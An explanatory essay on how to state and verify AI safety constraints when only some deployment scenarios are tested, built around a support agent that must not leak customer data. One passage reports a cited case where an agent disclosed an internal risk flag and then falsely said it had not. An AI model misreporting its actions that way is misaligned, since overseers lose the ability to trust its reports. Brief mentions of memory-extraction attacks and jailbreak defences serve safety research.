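# Guaranteeing AI Safety Constraints When Only Some Deployment Scenarios Have Been Checked

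## Constraints, scenarios and what a log leaves out

A safety constraint is a condition that an AI system must meet wherever people use it, such as not giving out a password or not moving money without permission. Developers can rarely check the condition in every situation the system will encounter. They check some situations, often ones that an earlier version encountered and recorded, and then release the new version into a larger and partly different set.

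Engineers and statisticians were studying what one can claim after checking only some scenarios long before language models existed. Worst-case reasoning, which requires a condition to hold under every possibility in a declared set, goes back to the decision theory of the 1950s. In 1959, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced a weaker requirement, that a condition hold with a stated probability. Problems of this form have since come up in power grids, insulin regulators and share portfolios.

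### A support agent and its filter

Suppose a company uses a language model as a customer support agent. The agent reads customers' messages, calls software tools (an order lookup, a refund form) and writes replies. The company has a log of 100,000 sessions handled by the current version. It is about to release a new version and expects 10 million sessions over the following year. The agent must never show one customer's data to another.

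The imaginary company's position is a common one. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the digital bank Nubank that answer questions about card deliveries and, in a later version, retrieve and change a customer's registered address. Agents with access to such records can leak them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, reports attacks that make an agent reveal its stored memory, including other users' records.

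An ordinary request can also lead to a leak. In a refund case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a shop's agent correctly determined that a supervisor had to review the customer's request because of an internal risk flag. It then told the customer about the flag and later reported that it had not. The leak concerned only the customer's own file, but the false report also matters for the support company, because it means the company cannot count disclosures by asking its agent.

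To keep the rule, the company puts a disclosure filter between the agent and the customer. The filter checks each draft reply for ten warning signs, such as an account number that does not match the logged-in customer. It multiplies each sign by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the filter blocks the reply and a person takes over the session. If the weights are high enough, the filter blocks nearly every reply, so the agent is safe but no longer useful. The company wants weights that keep the rule while blocking as few harmless replies as possible.

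### Notation

The configuration, *x*, is everything about the system that the developer sets. Here the company adjusts only the filter and keeps the model, its instructions and its tools fixed, so *x* is a list of ten numbers.

A scenario, *s*, is one situation the system may meet. For the support agent, it is a session, which consists of the customer's request, the account and its permissions, the records the agent's tools can access, and how the customer would respond to whatever the agent wrote. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless reply on one run and a harmful one on the next. We count those random draws as part of *s* so that *x* and *s* together determine what happens.

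The constraint takes the form

*g*(*x*, *s*) ≤ 0.

For the company, *g*(*x*, *s*) can be the number of pieces of other customers' data that reach the customer in session *s* when the filter has weights *x*. A session satisfies the constraint only if this number is 0. A human reviewer or a second model acting as a judge has to do the counting, and any counting mistakes will affect every figure that follows.

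Scenarios come from a population, which for the company is next year's 10 million sessions, or more exactly the process that will produce them. Write P for the probability distribution that describes it. The violation rate is the probability that the constraint fails in a scenario from that population:

*V*(*x*) = P{*s* : *g*(*x*, *s*) > 0}.

Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, call this quantity the risk of a decision. Their review covers a family of methods from control engineering for designing a system from a sample of the situations it may meet. They assume that P exists and that the designer does not know it, which fits the company's position well. In a 2009 tutorial, *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini note that the probabilities in P may express how much importance the designer attaches to each situation rather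 than how often it occurs. The company could give a session that touches medical purchases more weight than one about a lost parcel. *V*(*x*) would then no longer be the share of sessions that go wrong, and the company would have to say so.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest violation rate the company will accept. A worst-case guarantee requires *g*(*x*, *s*) ≤ 0 for every scenario in a declared set, while a chance constraint requires only *V*(*x*) ≤ ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the company accepts up to 1,000 disclosing sessions in an average year. At 1 in a million it accepts up to ten, and even at 1 in 10 million it should expect about one. The rule was "never", so any tolerance above zero relaxes it, and the company should make that choice knowingly.

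### Why tolerance and confidence are different quantities

Nobody can compute *V*(*x*) for the support agent in advance, because that would require the whole population. The company has to infer it from a limited number of sessions, and chance partly determines which sessions those are. Confidence, written 1 − β, is how often the method used to infer a bound gives a correct one.

Suppose the company announces that *V*(*x*) is at most 1 in 10,000, with 99.9% confidence. The 1 in 10,000 refers to sessions, but the 99.9% refers to logs: if a thousand companies in the same position each drew their own log and applied the same method, on average at most one would announce a false bound. The 99.9% is not the share of sessions that are safe, and a company whose bound is false may have a *V*(*x*) far above 1 in 10,000. Campi and colleagues point out in the tutorial that a sample can be as bad as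 the same situation drawn repeatedly, which gives no information about other situations.

An experiment in the 2021 review illustrates tolerance and confidence. Campi and colleagues generated 100 artificial patients, each with a cheap test result and a true severity of disease. They fitted a straight line with the narrowest constant-width band that contained all 100 patients. They then computed the exact share of the whole population that fell outside the band, which was possible because they had defined the population themselves. They repeated this 1,000 times with new patients. The share outside varied between runs but never exceeded 11%, and the calculated probability of exceeding 11% in a single run was 0.000773. The tolerance is therefore 11%, and the confidence for a single run of 100 patients is 1 − 0.000773.

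In the tutorial's formula, the number of scenarios a designer needs grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) also notes that confidence can be tightened with few extra scenarios. A developer can therefore set β as low as one in ten billion without needing many more. The resulting confidence level looks impressive, but it accounts only for bad luck in the draw, not for the possibility that the sessions came from the wrong population.

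### Three ways a log falls short

The usual mathematics assumes that the log is a set of independent draws from the population in which the new agent will work. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is limiting, but add that without any assumptions, no theory could connect past observations with future situations. The support company's log departs from the assumption in small ways. One customer may open five sessions about the same parcel, and a day's outage fills the log with near-copies of one complaint. Three other departures are larger and need different remedies.

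**The log is a finite sample of the right population.** Suppose the 100,000 sessions are a fair sample of next year's traffic, and the company can see exactly how the new agent behaves in each of them. The log still contains only 1% as many sessions as the year will. If the new agent breaks the rule by disclosing data in one session in a million, there will be about ten disclosures a year, but the company should still expect a clean log, because roughly 90% of logs this size would contain no failing session.

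*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at a larger scale, where a model gives only safe answers in a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, even with about 1.3 million conversations to analyse, the rarest behaviour its researchers could expect to measure was one that occurs in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would mean 50 disclosures a year, even if each support session held only one message.

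The company can address this by collecting more sessions, since each one is relevant evidence, and it can calculate how many it needs for a given tolerance. It can also oversample sessions in which a disclosure is more likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. As a partial substitute for more data, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries most likely to trigger a behaviour. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. This method needs less data, but the company has to trust the extrapolation.

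**The log lacks whole kinds of scenario.** Suppose the company plans to open the new agent to joint accounts, where two people share an order history but not their payment details. No logged session involves a joint account. If joint accounts make up 1% of next year's traffic, or 100,000 sessions, the overall violation rate could be as high as 1% even if the agent committed no violations in the kinds of session the log contains. A log ten times larger from the same source would not lower that figure.

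New tools have the same effect. Nubank's card-delivery agent gained tools to retrieve and update a customer's address in its fourth version, so conversations with the first three versions could not include any use of them. Gaps can also come from record-keeping. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with a file attached, partly for technical reasons. They say that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Writing test cases by hand does not reliably close such gaps. Alcobaça and colleagues observe that handwritten cases test the scenarios somebody thought to write down and may miss tool states that real customers encounter.

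The company needs either a restriction or an assumption here. It can send every joint-account session to a human, which removes those sessions from the agent's population. Or it can assume something about them, for instance that disclosures there are at most five times as frequent as elsewhere, and justify that limit. Synthetic customers of the kind Nubank uses to screen its agents before release can supply evidence about a kind of session nobody has logged, but only on the assumption that real customers will behave in much the same way. If the company runs a small pilot with real joint accounts, it will have too little data instead of none, a problem it knows how to handle.

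**The log records situations that an older system shaped.** Finally, even if next year's customers want the same things as last year's, the log contains only conversations with the old agent. That agent opened by asking for an order number, so the logged customers typed one. The new agent searches by name. Its search will sometimes return two people with the same name, which makes a disclosure likely, and the log contains neither the search nor its result. Counting disclosures in the log would therefore give the company the violation rate of the old agent, which it is about to retire.

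Companies that continually improve their agents face this problem at every release. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that serve live traffic while an inspection process collects their confirmed failures. Developers use those failures to repair the agent. Before releasing the repaired version, they compare it with the one in service. The sessions available in each round were produced partly by the version being replaced.

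To address this, the company has to replay the log faithfully. That means putting the new agent into each recorded situation, discarding what the old agent said next, and letting the new one respond with tools that return what they would have returned in production. More sessions from the old agent would not help, nor would an assumption about joint accounts. The results depend heavily on how closely the tools and surrounding software match production. When Williams and colleagues traced their forecasting errors for one release, they found that the largest came mainly from mismatches between the replay and live environments, and less from changes in what users were asking.

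The same authors argue that replaying representative traffic makes coverage largely a matter of having enough conversations and a check sensitive enough to notice a failure. This is a fair description for the traffic they sampled, but it doesn't extend to joint accounts or to a new tool. They acknowledge that their forecasts are conditional on the sampled traffic, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness to a step-change in what a model can do.

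### The order of work

The company should first define which population its guarantee covers, what counts as a disclosure, and who does the counting. Next it decides whether the requirement must hold in every scenario or in all but a tolerated fraction. It should preferably do this before searching for filter weights, since a tolerance picked afterwards is likely to be whatever the agent happens to achieve. Then it searches for ten weights that meet the requirement while blocking as few replies as possible.

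The company then tests the chosen weights, usually on sessions not used in the search, because weights tend to pass on the sessions they were tuned to. For some problems, though, the scenario approach yields both a design and a valid bound from the same data. Next, the company corrects the result for what the log lacks, by restricting the agent's use or adding an assumption. Finally, it states the result and its conditions. It might write, "Outside joint accounts, the agent discloses another customer's data in at most 1 session in 10,000, with 99.9% confidence, provided that next year's requests resemble the logged ones and that the replayed tools behaved like the real ones."

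## Defining what it means to satisfy a constraint robustly

The support company has to decide what it means for the new agent to follow a rule across 10 million sessions. At least five definitions are in use, and an agent can satisfy one of them while failing another badly.

The disclosure rule alone is a poor way to compare them, because its *g* is a count and can't fall below zero. Suppose the agent also pays refunds, and a refund must not exceed the price of the order. For this rule, *g*(*x*, *s*) is the refund minus the price, in euros. On a €50 order, a €30 refund gives −20, which satisfies the constraint, and a €60 refund gives +10, which violates it.

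### Five definitions

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Worst case | *g*(*x*, *s*) ≤ 0 for every *s* in an uncertainty set *U* |
| Chance constraint | *V*(*x*) ≤ ε |
| Average | the mean of *g*(*x*, *s*) over the population is at most 0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | the mean of *g*(*x*, *s*) over the worst ε share of the population is at most 0 |
| Distributional robustness | the violation rate is at most ε under every distribution in an ambiguity set |

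The uncertainty set *U* is the declared set of scenarios that a worst-case guarantee covers. It needs no probabilities, only a boundary.

Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the average of *g* over the worst fraction ε of sessions. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the company would average *g* over the worst 1,000 of next year's 10 million sessions.

An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions, any of which might turn out to describe next year's sessions. The company's set could contain every mix of traffic in which joint accounts make up between 0 and 3% of sessions. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2024), a NASA paper on designing aircraft wings from sampled flying conditions, gives a reason for using such a set. A design depends heavily on the uncertainty set or distribution the designer assumes, and if the assumption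 is poor, the design can perform much worse in practice than predicted. Requiring the constraint to hold for a family of distributions makes the result depend less on the designer's assumption.

### Which definitions imply which

A worst-case guarantee implies a chance constraint if *U* covers enough of the population. When the constraint holds throughout *U*, every violation lies outside *U*, so *V*(*x*) is at most the probability that a scenario falls outside *U*. Anderson and Sojoudi prove a version of this for neural network outputs in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. If a set contains the output with probability at least 1 − ε, then the network's safety level is at least the lowest level in that set with probability at least 1 − ε. If the company proves its rule for every session with a single account holder, and those sessions are 99% of traffic,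 it has shown only that *V*(*x*) is at most 1%.

The conditional value-at-risk constraint implies both the chance constraint and the average constraint. If more than an ε share of sessions violated the refund rule, every session in the worst ε share would have *g* above zero, so their mean would also be above zero, violating the conditional value-at-risk constraint. The average constraint follows because the mean over all sessions can't exceed the mean over the worst ones.

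The reverse implications do not hold. In the next table, ε is 1 in 10,000, and every session that follows the refund rule stays €20 below the limit.

| Overpayments | Mean of *g* | *V*(*x*) | Mean of the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 in 40% of sessions | −€8 | 40% | +€10 |
| €1,000,000 in 1 session in 20,000 | +€30 | 1 in 20,000 | +€499,990 |
| €10,000 in 1 session in 20,000 | −€19.50 | 1 in 20,000 | +€4,990 |
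| €10 in 1 session in 20,000 | −€20 | 1 in 20,000 | −€5 |

The agent that overpays in 40% of sessions meets only the average requirement. The one that occasionally gives away a million euros meets only the chance constraint, which limits how often violations happen but not their size. If its rare overpayments are €10,000 instead, the agent meets the average requirement and the chance constraint but fails on conditional value-at-risk. If they are €10, it meets all three, although it still breaks the rule 500 times a year. Crespo and colleagues make the same point about wings: two designs can become unstable about equally often but differ greatly in how violent the instability is.

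The average and conditional value-at-risk behave differently for the disclosure rule because no session can have fewer than zero disclosures. Nothing offsets a violation, so the mean can be zero only if the violation rate is zero. To get a requirement weaker than "never", the company would have to replace the 0 with a positive budget, such as an average of 0.01 disclosed records per session.

Distributional robustness lies between the chance constraint and the worst case, and its strength depends on the ambiguity set. If the set contains only P, the requirement is the ordinary chance constraint. If it contains every distribution on *U*, the constraint must hold in the worst case, because if any scenario fails, one of those distributions puts all its weight on that scenario. With a set between these extremes, the company gets *V*(*x*) ≤ ε for next year as long as the true distribution is in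 the set.

### What a bounded average leaves open

Developers often control averages because averages are easy to optimise. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a new task, can make the model worse at refusing harmful requests. A common defence limits the average deterioration over a set of safety prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that this defence can leave a considerable share of the prompts badly affected.

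Let *Z* ≥ 0 be the severity of the failure in a random scenario, μ the cap on its average, and τ > μ the level above which a failure counts as severe. The proposition is that, for any α between 0 and 1 with ατ < μ, *Z* can have an average of at most μ and still exceed τ with probability at least α.

The proof constructs one by letting *Z* equal τ + η with probability α and 0 otherwise, where η is a positive number small enough that α(τ + η) ≤ μ. Such an η exists because ατ < μ. The average of *Z* is α(τ + η), which is within the cap, and *Z* exceeds τ with probability exactly α.

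For the support company, let *Z* be the number of other customers' records that a session discloses. The company caps the average at μ = 0.01 and calls a session severe if it discloses more than τ = 9 records. An agent that discloses ten records in 0.1% of sessions has an average of 0.01 and produces 10,000 severe sessions a year. An agent that discloses one record in 1% of sessions has the same average but no severe sessions.

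The average does limit how often severe failures can occur. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average μ exceeds τ with probability at most μ/τ, which here is about 0.11%. So the proposition means that a company can't claim a better bound than μ/τ from the average alone, not that a company with a tiny average could have severe failures in half its sessions. This bound is often too large to be useful.

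Even this limit disappears if good results can offset bad ones. In the fine-tuning case, the averaged quantity is the new model's loss on a safe answer minus the old model's loss, which is negative wherever the new model has improved. With large enough improvements elsewhere, any share of prompts below 100% can deteriorate by any amount while the average stays at zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the average with a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety prompts whose deterioration exceeds τ. Their constraint compares the new model with the old one, so a prompt on which the old model already failed can pass. Similarly, a company whose rule was "no worse than the current agent" would accept the disclosures that the current agent already makes.

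### Margins

A yes-or-no check gives the same result for a refund one cent below the limit and a refund €40 below it, but a margin distinguishes them. For the refund rule, the margin is −*g*. The margin is harder to define for a rule about a whole session, because the agent can come close to breaking it at many different moments.

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "eventually". Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever it drops below −10. Two signals comply, but one does so by such a small margin that a little noise is enough to make it fail. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a signal that satisfies the rule as its distance from the nearest signal that breaks it.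 If the signal breaks the rule, its robustness degree is minus its distance from the nearest signal that satisfies it. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment.

That distance is usually hard to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas estimate it from the parts of the rule. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) uses the same method for signal temporal logic, whose basic statements are inequalities between numbers. The margin of an inequality is the amount by which it holds. "Not" reverses the sign of a margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. For signals recorded in steps, "always" takes the smallest margin over the period and "eventually" takes the largest (*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, 2020).

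Suppose the company requires that the disclosure filter's total never exceed 5 during a session, and that it fall to 2 or below at least once in the last three replies, so that no session ends while the agent is still handling a suspicious record. One session with five replies looks like this:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter total | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 − total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
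| 2 − total | – | – | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The margin for "Never exceed 5" is the smallest value in its row, 0.5. The margin for "Fall to 2 at least once" is the largest value in its row, 0.8. The session must meet both conditions, so its margin is the smaller of the two, 0.5. Any session whose totals all differ from these by less than 0.5 also satisfies the rule. If the last reply had scored 2.3, the second condition and the whole session would both have had a margin of −0.3.

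The estimate is conservative. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0, and the rule requires it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by up to 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but the estimate is only 1, because the calculation measures the distance to the nearest edge of each interval separately. A positive estimate always means that the signal complies and a negative one that it doesn't, but an estimate of exactly zero is inconclusive.

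These margins account for a signal's values but not its timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some point within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, another spikes briefly, and the third nearly misses the deadline. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same margin. Donzé and Maler therefore add time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. The company would need this measure for a rule such as "hand over to a person within two minutes".

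The earlier definitions apply to margins if *g* is the negative of the margin. The worst case then requires every scenario in *U* to have a margin of at least zero. For the chance constraint, *SENTIL* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring running systems, defines the probability of satisfying a rule as the probability that a recorded run has a positive margin. Anderson and Sojoudi look for the largest margin that a network reaches with probability at least 1 − ε. This margin is never lower than the worst-case margin and is often much higher.

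A margin is useful only to the extent that the quantity it measures tracks actual violations of the constraint. If a session leaks an address without setting off any of the filter's ten warning signs, it will have a comfortable margin despite the leak.

### Small changes to the input

Research on image classifiers tests robustness by altering the input slightly and checking whether the output changes. Ordinary training minimises the average error on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training minimises the error under the worst alteration in a specified set. Adversarial training protects against attacks but tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

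*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a requirement between average-case and worst-case performance. It defines a probability distribution over small alterations to each image. The classifier meets the requirement on an image if it is right for all but a small fraction of these alterations, such as 1%, and training minimises the share of images on which it fails. The definition therefore has two layers, one for the alterations of a single image and one for the population of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method beat every alternative tested by six percentage points when the target was robustness to 99% of alterations.

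They justify ignoring the remaining 1% by arguing that a few rare alterations account for most of the accuracy lost in worst-case training. This reasoning works if alterations arise by chance, like typing errors, but not if a fraudster is looking for exactly those rare alterations. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that certificates for random noise may fail completely against an adversary, and they recommend studying the two settings with different methods.

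Theorists have since examined the requirement itself. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) replaces the adversary who searches for the worst alteration with a "lazy" one who only picks a set of alterations and their probabilities, and investigates when standard training methods can then succeed. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) studies whether classifiers that are optimal in this sense exist, and connects the requirement to conditional value-at-risk. *PRBench* (2025) provides a benchmark, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) continues the work on training methods.

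Researchers have applied similar relaxations to language models. SmoothLLM defends a model by sending it several randomly altered copies of a prompt, on the theory that an attack hidden in the prompt will stop working once enough characters change. Its original guarantee assumed that every alteration above a certain size defeats the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead allows the attack to survive a small fraction ε of those alterations. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random rewordings that keep the meaning intact shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, and that correcting for this shift raises the share of examples with a certificate.

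### When the same session can end either way

Section 1 counted the model's random draws as part of the scenario. Separating them out helps show where violations come from, so from here on *s* is a session without those draws, and *p*(*s*) is the probability that the constraint fails when the agent runs in *s*. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of a query. They measure it because one response shows only whether the model failed, whereas *p*(*s*) varies continuously and can reveal danger in a query that has so far produced only safe answers. It can therefore serve as a kind of margin for rules about text, which have no obvious measure of distance to a violation.

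With δ as the largest failure probability that the company will accept in a single session, three requirements are possible:

- Every session: sup *p*(*s*) ≤ δ, where sup means the largest value over the declared set (or the limit the values approach).
- Most sessions: P{*p*(*s*) ≤ δ} ≥ 1 − ε.
- On average: the mean of *p*(*s*) is at most ε.

The mean of *p*(*s*) is the violation rate *V*(*x*). A chance constraint on sessions together with their random draws therefore limits only the average of *p*(*s*), and it has the weaknesses of an average.

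Setting δ to zero is rarely realistic for a language model on its own. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which develops bounds on *p* for one fixed prompt, notes that safety training can make a harmful output extremely unlikely but seldom impossible. To guarantee that the agent never violates the constraint, the company would need a safeguard that does not depend on the model's sampled outputs, such as access controls that block the agent from other customers' records.

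If *p*(*s*) is at most δ in every session, the average is also at most δ. If *p*(*s*) is at most δ in all but an ε share of sessions, the average is at most δ + ε. A bound on the average limits individual sessions only weakly, again by Markov's inequality. With an average of 0.1%, up to 10% of sessions could have a failure probability of 1%.

Suppose agent A has a 0.1% chance of disclosing data in each session, while agent B always discloses data in 0.1% of sessions and never in the rest. Each should produce about 10,000 disclosures in a year of 10 million sessions.

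| Requirement | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of *p*(*s*) at most 0.1% | holds | holds |
| *p*(*s*) at most 0.2% in every session | holds | fails |
| *p*(*s*) at most 0.01% in at least 99.9% of sessions | fails | holds |

Running each system once on each of the 100,000 logged sessions can't distinguish the two systems. If the sessions are independent draws, the number of failures follows the same distribution for both, with an average of 100. To tell the systems apart, the company would have to run the failing sessions again. System B would fail in all of them, while system A would probably fail in none.

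The difference matters when someone can repeat a request. A customer who repeats a request 100 times has about a 9.5% chance of obtaining someone else's data from system A, whatever the request. With system B, the same customer gets the data on the first attempt or never. An attacker who has found one of B's failing requests can use it whenever they like. If the company can recognise the sessions in which B fails, it can remove those failures by sending the sessions to a person. This would not work for system A, because its failures are not confined to a particular group of sessions.

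Jones and colleagues use three measures of risk, and only two of them tell system A from system B. The worst-query risk is the largest *p* among the sampled queries, which is 0.1% for A and will be 100% for B as soon as the sample includes one failing session. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose *p* exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, it is zero for A and 0.1% for B. Their aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each query runs once:

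1 − (1 − *p*(*s*₁))(1 − *p*(*s*₂)) … (1 − *p*(*s*ₙ)).

This is about 63% for both systems when averaged over possible sets of 1,000 sessions. System A shows that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous.

### Several rules, and rates per session, customer and year

Suppose the company has ten rules, and the agent breaks each of them in 1 session in 10,000. The share of sessions in which it breaks at least one rule could be as low as 1 in 10,000, if the failures all fall in the same sessions, or as high as 1 in 1,000, if they never coincide. A joint requirement limits this combined share. Crespo and colleagues express it as an intersection, so a scenario counts as a success only if it lies in the success set of every requirement. The simplest way to guarantee a joint rate of 1 in 10,000 is to hold each rule to 1 in 100,000, which may be stricter than necessary.

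Under the worst-case definition, satisfying ten rules separately is the same as satisfying them jointly, because if each rule holds in every scenario of *U*, all ten hold in every scenario. The two can still differ for averages, since each rule's *g* can have a mean below zero while the largest of the ten values in each session has a mean above zero.

The unit of the rate matters as much. Suppose *V*(*x*) is 1 in 10,000 sessions, and the 10 million sessions come from 500,000 customers with 20 sessions each. If failures are independent, each customer has about a 0.2% chance of seeing someone else's data during the year, and about 1,000 customers will. But if the agent always fails for customers who share a name with another customer, as few as 50 customers could account for all 1,000 disclosures. The rate per session is the same, but the rate per customer is 20 times lower. Neither rate counts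 the people whose data leaked, who were not in the session and may not have contacted the company all year.

At this rate, at least one disclosure during the year is practically certain. For the company to have a 99% chance of a year with none, *V*(*x*) has to be about 1 in a billion, assuming failures are independent.

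## Choosing between every scenario and most scenarios

The support company can interpret "never" in its rule as a worst-case guarantee or as a chance constraint, which allows a violation with probability at most ε. Testing can support a chance constraint but rarely a worst-case guarantee, so the company has a practical reason to prefer the chance constraint. Whether it is good enough depends on how many sessions there will be, how bad one violation is, and who decides which sessions occur.

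### What a tolerance allows in a year

With a violation rate of ε, the company should expect ε*n* violations in *n* sessions. If the sessions are independent, each passes with probability 1 − ε and all of them pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 10 million sessions, the figures are:

| Violation rate | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one | Violation-free sessions needed to show it at 95% confidence |
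|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 3 billion |

The rate in the last row gives a 99% chance of a year without disclosures, since setting (1 − ε)ⁿ to 0.99 makes ε about 0.01/*n*. Three billion test sessions are 300 years of the company's traffic, and the agent and its customers would have to stay the same throughout. The data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, as in the scenario approach. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves the same proportionality for a method that keeps an AI system's violation probabilities below user-set thresholds.

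The company has an upper limit even without assuming independence, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than ε*n*. Dependence can concentrate violations in fewer, worse years. If faulty software updates cause disclosures 100 at a time, a rate of 1 in 10 million means one batch a century on average, instead of one disclosure a year.

A company that can accept a few violations can set its tolerance by how many it can handle. Suppose its privacy team can investigate 20 disclosures a year. If the system is used 10 million times a year, a tolerance of 2 in a million allows an average of 20 disclosures, and the team would get more than 20 in about 44% of years. To stay within 20 in 95% of years, the average has to be about 14, which means a tolerance of 1.4 in a million.

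### Reasons to require every scenario

Some violations do severe or permanent harm. The company can reclaim an excessive refund, but it can't take back a customer's home address once its agent has given it to the customer's violent ex-partner. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, makes a similar distinction in one of its five criteria for tracking a capability, which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

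Severity alone, though, is a reason for a smaller tolerance, not a tolerance of zero. Aviation authorities accept a nonzero failure rate even for flight control. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit as 10⁻⁹ per working hour. But it is difficult to show that a system meets such a rate. Aviation relies on strict control over how engineers specify, write and trace software, and Levy and Perl stress that this works for deterministic code, which a language model is not. If the support company's only evidence is test sessions, it can't show a failure rate near 10⁻⁹. Severe harm therefore still gives the company a reason to adopt an every-scenario requirement, because only an argument that covers a whole set of scenarios at once can realistically support a rate that low.

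A tolerance also allows all the violations to affect the same group of people. Suppose 2,500 customers share a name and a town with another customer, and together they account for 50,000 of the year's sessions. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows 1,000 disclosures that year. If all of them happen in those 50,000 sessions, the group's violation rate is 2%. A customer in the group with 20 sessions a year then has about a one-in-three chance of receiving someone else's data, most likely a namesake's.

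The company can address this without demanding perfection by setting a separate tolerance for each group. gRoMA, a statistical tool that Levy and Perl propose for certifying AI systems, assesses each category of output separately because a network may be more reliable on some categories than on others. However, separate tolerances need more data. The log should contain about 500 sessions from customers with namesakes, and even if all 500 are clean, they support a bound of only about 0.6%. The company also has to think of a group before it can set a tolerance for it.

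### Opponents and repeated attempts

So far the sessions have come from ordinary traffic. An attacker who wants other people's data can choose the sessions and try again after each failure.

System A from the previous section has a 0.1% chance of disclosure in every session, so someone who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone attacking system B, which always fails in a few particular sessions, only needs to find one of them.

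Suppose the company improves system B until only 1 in a billion ordinary sessions fails. The system then meets the strictest tolerance in the table, but an opponent who finds one of the remaining failing scenarios still succeeds every time. Meeting a tolerance measured on ordinary traffic, however small, is therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform against an opponent.

Published methods mostly leave out adversaries who adapt. Jones and colleagues assume in their misuse forecasts that a fixed process generates the queries independently, so nobody learns from a refusal. Levy and Perl's certificate covers only failures that arise by chance and excludes malicious attacks.

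The company could limit each account to 20 attempts, which would reduce an opponent's chance of success against system A to about 2%, at least until the opponent opens another account. The limit would not protect system B from a known failing scenario. The company could also hire testers to attack the agent and set a maximum failure rate for their sessions, but the measured rate would apply only to those testers' methods, and next year's opponents may use others.

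Requiring every scenario helps only if the declared set includes everything an opponent can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For the support agent, a list of known tricks would be a bad set. "Any sequence of messages from any logged-in account" is better, because it covers everything an opponent who has only the chat window can do.

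### Reasons to accept most scenarios

Sometimes no useful configuration satisfies the constraint in every scenario. Suppose a customer's former partner knows the customer's password and the answers to all the security questions, and types what the customer would type. The two sessions are identical to the agent, so any filter that lets the customer see the order history also shows it to the former partner. A filter that blocks both is safe but useless, because the customer can't see the order history either.

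Engineers meet the same problem in physical design. Crespo and colleagues note that physics may prevent a wing from remaining stable in every recorded flying condition. They recommend a different kind of design, instead of more tuning, if the designer can't accept the exceptions. The support company could likewise change the system instead of its weights by requiring a code from the customer's phone. Or it could shrink the declared set to sessions in which the account holder is typing. The guarantee would then not cover the former partner, but the company would at least have stated the exception openly.

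Another argument for "most" is that the worst scenario may be extremely unlikely. A guarantee for every conceivable session would have to cover two simultaneous database faults that swap two customers' records just as one of them asks for a refund. Crespo and colleagues warn that designs built for the worst case often perform worse than others in most of the conditions they will meet. As with rare alterations to an image, the argument holds only when scenarios arise by chance. Even then, it is weak if the only evidence that a scenario is unlikely is its absence from the log. If the company excludes unlikely scenarios, it can still limit the damage in them. Crespo and colleagues distinguish "risk-agnostic" designs, which ignore the size of failures in the excluded scenarios, from "risk-averse" ones, which penalise it.

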